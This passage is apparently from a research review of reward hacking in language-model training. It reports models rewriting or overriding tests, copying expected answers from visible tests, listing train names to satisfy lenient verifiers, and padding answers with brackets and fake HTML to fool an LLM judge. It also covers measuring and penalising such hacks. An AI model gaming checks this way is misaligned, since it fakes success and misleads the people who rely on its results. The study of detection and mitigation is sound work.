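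The hack rate at the start of the contaminated run, "nearly zero", could be any of a wide range of low rates. If the model hacked as often as its demonstrations did, a batch of 32 puzzles with, say, eight answers each would contain about three hacks. Even at a rate of one in 10,000 answers, a hundred such batches would contain two or three. Training could easily have sampled the hack early on, so this was a far easier case than an output with a probability of one in a billion.

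The hack could also spread easily, because rewriting the test is much the same on every puzzle and earns reward even on puzzles the model can't actually solve.

The demonstrations affected both whether the models learned a hack and which one they learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always overrode the test, as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that learned to hack without demonstrations, changed the target to a number it could reach. It had presumably done this, or something similar, occasionally before the behaviour became common.

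The behavior carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the share of passing solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most of those solutions copied expected answers from the tests rather than rewriting the tests. In terms of the toy models, training had raised the probability of outputs that it had never rewarded but that share some feature with the hack.

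*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzles with hacks in 10% of the demonstrations, and the model again quickly learned to exploit the test. Adding a second reward, learned adversarially from the demonstrations, kept hacking low and brought accuracy close to that of a model trained on the true reward. The method works only if the demonstrations mostly show good behaviour.

A hack can also appear late in training. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo-3-7B on logic puzzles in which the model sees some trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to state a rule that explains the labels. A correct rule might be that trains with a red car go east. The model can instead list the eastbound trains by name, and a verifier that only compares labels will accept the list. A stricter verifier renames the trains before checking the answer,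 so a list of names fails but a real rule still works.

The team trained two copies of the model, one on each verifier, for about 500 steps. For the copy trained on the lenient verifier, the two verifiers' scores rose together until around step 250. The lenient score then kept climbing while the strict one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. The copy trained on the strict verifier showed no such gap.

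Events happen in the same order in Geodesic's simulations, where the faithful solution dominates first and the hack becomes more common once honest progress stops. The match may be a coincidence, since there was one run per verifier. Without the shortcut's starting rate, we also can't tell whether step 250 is early or late. There is a hint of the same pattern in the released models. Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts from Olmo-3 32B on 1,000 tasks, and 13 from Olmo-3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer. Zero in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, three times the starting probability of Bad, so a clean test of that size is weak evidence that further training is safe.

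### Estimating a rate too low to observe

If developers could measure the probability of a hack before anyone had seen it, they could compare that probability with the number of samples in the planned run. The research group EleutherAI tried to measure it with importance sampling, which makes hacks artificially common and then corrects the estimate to account for the change.

The researchers started the studied model off with the opening words of a line of reasoning that leads toward a hack, and let it continue. If $z_i$ is the opening used in attempt $i$, $q$ is the distribution that the openings came from, $p$ is the studied model's own distribution, and $E_i$ is 1 when the attempt ends in a hack and 0 otherwise, the estimated hack rate over $m$ attempts is

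$$\hat p(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)}$$

An opening that the studied model would almost never write gets a tiny weight. To get natural openings, the group fine-tuned a copy of the model on hacks that included no reasoning, then had the copy generate its own reasoning.

They tested the method on GPT-OSS-20b as the model gradually learned to exploit flawed graders for programming problems, and they also measured the rate of hacks by brute-force sampling. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was three in a billion and the measured rate was about three in 10,000. The measured rate is noisy because it is based on two hacks in roughly 10,000 attempts, but that noise can't explain a 100,000-fold gap. The estimates came close to the measured rate only after hacks had become common, and at three late checkpoints they exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability.

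The failure occurred because the openings all led toward deliberate exploitation, while the early hacks mostly looked like accidents. At the third checkpoint, 62% of the 56 hacks contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. By the fifth, when hacks were common, only 17% lacked such a word. This matters for rare bad outputs in general, because a search for the deliberate version can miss the innocent-looking version that the model produces, and reinforcement learning would reward both.

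The slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints was more useful than their level, and it correctly separated the kinds of hack that later became common from those that didn't. EleutherAI warns that the test was too easy, because it mostly required telling a model trained on hacks from models trained on something else. The studied model also learned by imitating examples rather than by reinforcement learning, so the experiment concerns how to measure a rare hack, not whether training drifts toward it.

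### Penalising steep gradients

The KL penalty is the standard defence against all of this, but it slows training, and many recent developers have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, propose a replacement that doesn't tie the policy to its starting point. Where $J(\theta)$ is the expected learned reward, training maximises

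$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

with $\gamma$ setting the strength. The penalty steers training toward flat regions, where a small change of parameters hardly changes the reward. The argument is that similar answers usually deserve similar scores, so a sharp peak in the learned reward is probably an error.

The Nietzsche experiment had already provided some evidence for this. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* reports that, in the variant without a cap on the reward, models trained on the flawed reward ended on much steeper peaks than models trained on the sound one, though the difference showed only under fairly large changes to the parameters.

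Ackermann and colleagues compared the penalties on Qwen2.5 models. In the RLHF test, another language model judged how often answers beat reference answers. In the mathematics test, a weak language model judged answers to school problems during training. The table gives the true accuracy after training.

| Penalty | RLHF win rate, 1.5B model | RLHF win rate, 3B model | Mathematics accuracy, 1.5B model |
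|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.6% | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| None | 21.7% | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| KL | 27.6% | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 29.2% | 59.2% | 67.8% |

The fall from 37.5% to 1.9% is a severe case of reward hacking that nobody deliberately introduced. In a similar run with a smaller model, the policy got undeserved high scores from the judge by writing many brackets and invented HTML tags, which normal answers to school problems rarely contain. This may be the best example among these experiments of training finding strange outputs by itself. But the policy may have been able to reach these outputs gradually, because an answer can contain any number of stray brackets.

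The gradient penalty probably would not stop a policy with separate logits from drifting toward Bad. The gradient is almost zero when the policy nearly always returns Good or nearly always returns Bad. Its squared length is about 0.011 at the start of the three-output example and 0.005 halfway between Good and Bad, so the penalty is larger while the policy is learning something useful than while it is going wrong. The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes continuous outputs and a smooth true reward, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour a region that is flat but wrong. They saw no such case in their experiments, but gradient regularisation made hacks more likely in one of Moya and colleagues' bandits.

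### Agreement and conflict with the toy models

Some studies of imperfect verifiers conclude that a trained model merely inherits its hacks from the model it started as, and others conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that both can be right, depending on how many prompts the verifier accepts the same wrong answer for. They tested this on a transformer small enough that they could calculate the probability of every response exactly. It had to multiply 64 different pairs of single-digit numbers, and for each pair the verifier accepted the right product and one wrong answer.

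Before training on this reward, the hacked share was 12.8%. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, the share fell to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16%, but results varied too much between runs to count this as a clear rise. With steps three times as large, the share rose by 60 percentage points, increasing in all ten runs. In a version with separate parameters for each problem, how widely the verifier accepted a wrong answer made almost no difference.

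This supports the calculation in which Bad is the same trick on many prompts and overtakes answers that the model must learn one at a time. That calculation assumed that the reward overrated the trick on every prompt. If the trick gets a low reward on some prompts, each low reward also makes it less likely on all the others. A hack that earns a high reward only occasionally can therefore become rarer through the same parameter sharing that spreads a hack that works on every prompt.

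The dependence on step size fits the toy models less well. At the two largest step sizes, training amplified even the wrong answers that were accepted on only one problem, and accuracy on those problems collapsed. Gradient flow has no step size, so it can't predict this. The simulations with sampled updates show that large steps can make a policy settle on one output early, but Li and colleagues got the effect with exact gradients, so it doesn't require unlucky sampling.

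Errors in a real test suite behaved more like the narrow case. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a larger set of about 100 per task. Zhang preregistered the main analyses. After 400 steps, the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new tasks. The original tests rewarded some wrong programs, and about half of the suspicious passes were real bugs. But the untrained model already wrote wrong programs, and they were as common in the first steps of training as at the end. They did not become more common in a run twice as long.

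A bug of this kind usually belongs to one task, so it gains little from other tasks, and it earns only the same reward as a correct program. The toy models predict that it grows on tasks where it is more common than the correct program and shrinks on the others, so the total can stay flat. Zhang could predict which tasks would reward wrong programs from 16 samples per task taken before training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Sixteen samples would almost always miss a program as rare as Bad, so most of the wrongly rewarded programs in these runs were probably common from the start.

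The experiments conflict more clearly with the toy model over where training ends up. Ackermann and colleagues also tested a method that regularly resets the reference policy in the KL penalty to the current policy. In theory, the best policy after four rounds of this is the same as under a penalty a quarter as strong. In the three-output example, cutting $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.025 would raise Bad from 1.4% to 86%. Yet resets raised the win rate of a Pythia 1B summariser from 62% to 78%, and no fixed penalty they tried matched this. The formula for the best policy is evidently a poor guide to where these runs ended up. They may have stopped well short of that policy, or their reward models may have had no error as damaging as the one on Bad.

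Toy models that give the hack a higher reward predict that a lower starting probability delays the hack's takeover but doesn't change the outcome. In *Countdown-Code*, how well this prediction holds varies from model to model. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 demonstrations each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B behaved as predicted, and ended up hacking about 80% of the time with every mixture. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the demonstrations were hacks, and at 45% or more with the other mixtures.

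Longer training might have closed that gap. Ties in reward could also explain it. When the model can already solve a puzzle, the hack earns no more than an honest answer, so which one it ends up favoring depends on the starting odds. That wouldn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever hacked by the end of training, since it went through the same fine-tuning on 1.2% hacks as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and started from a similarly low rate.
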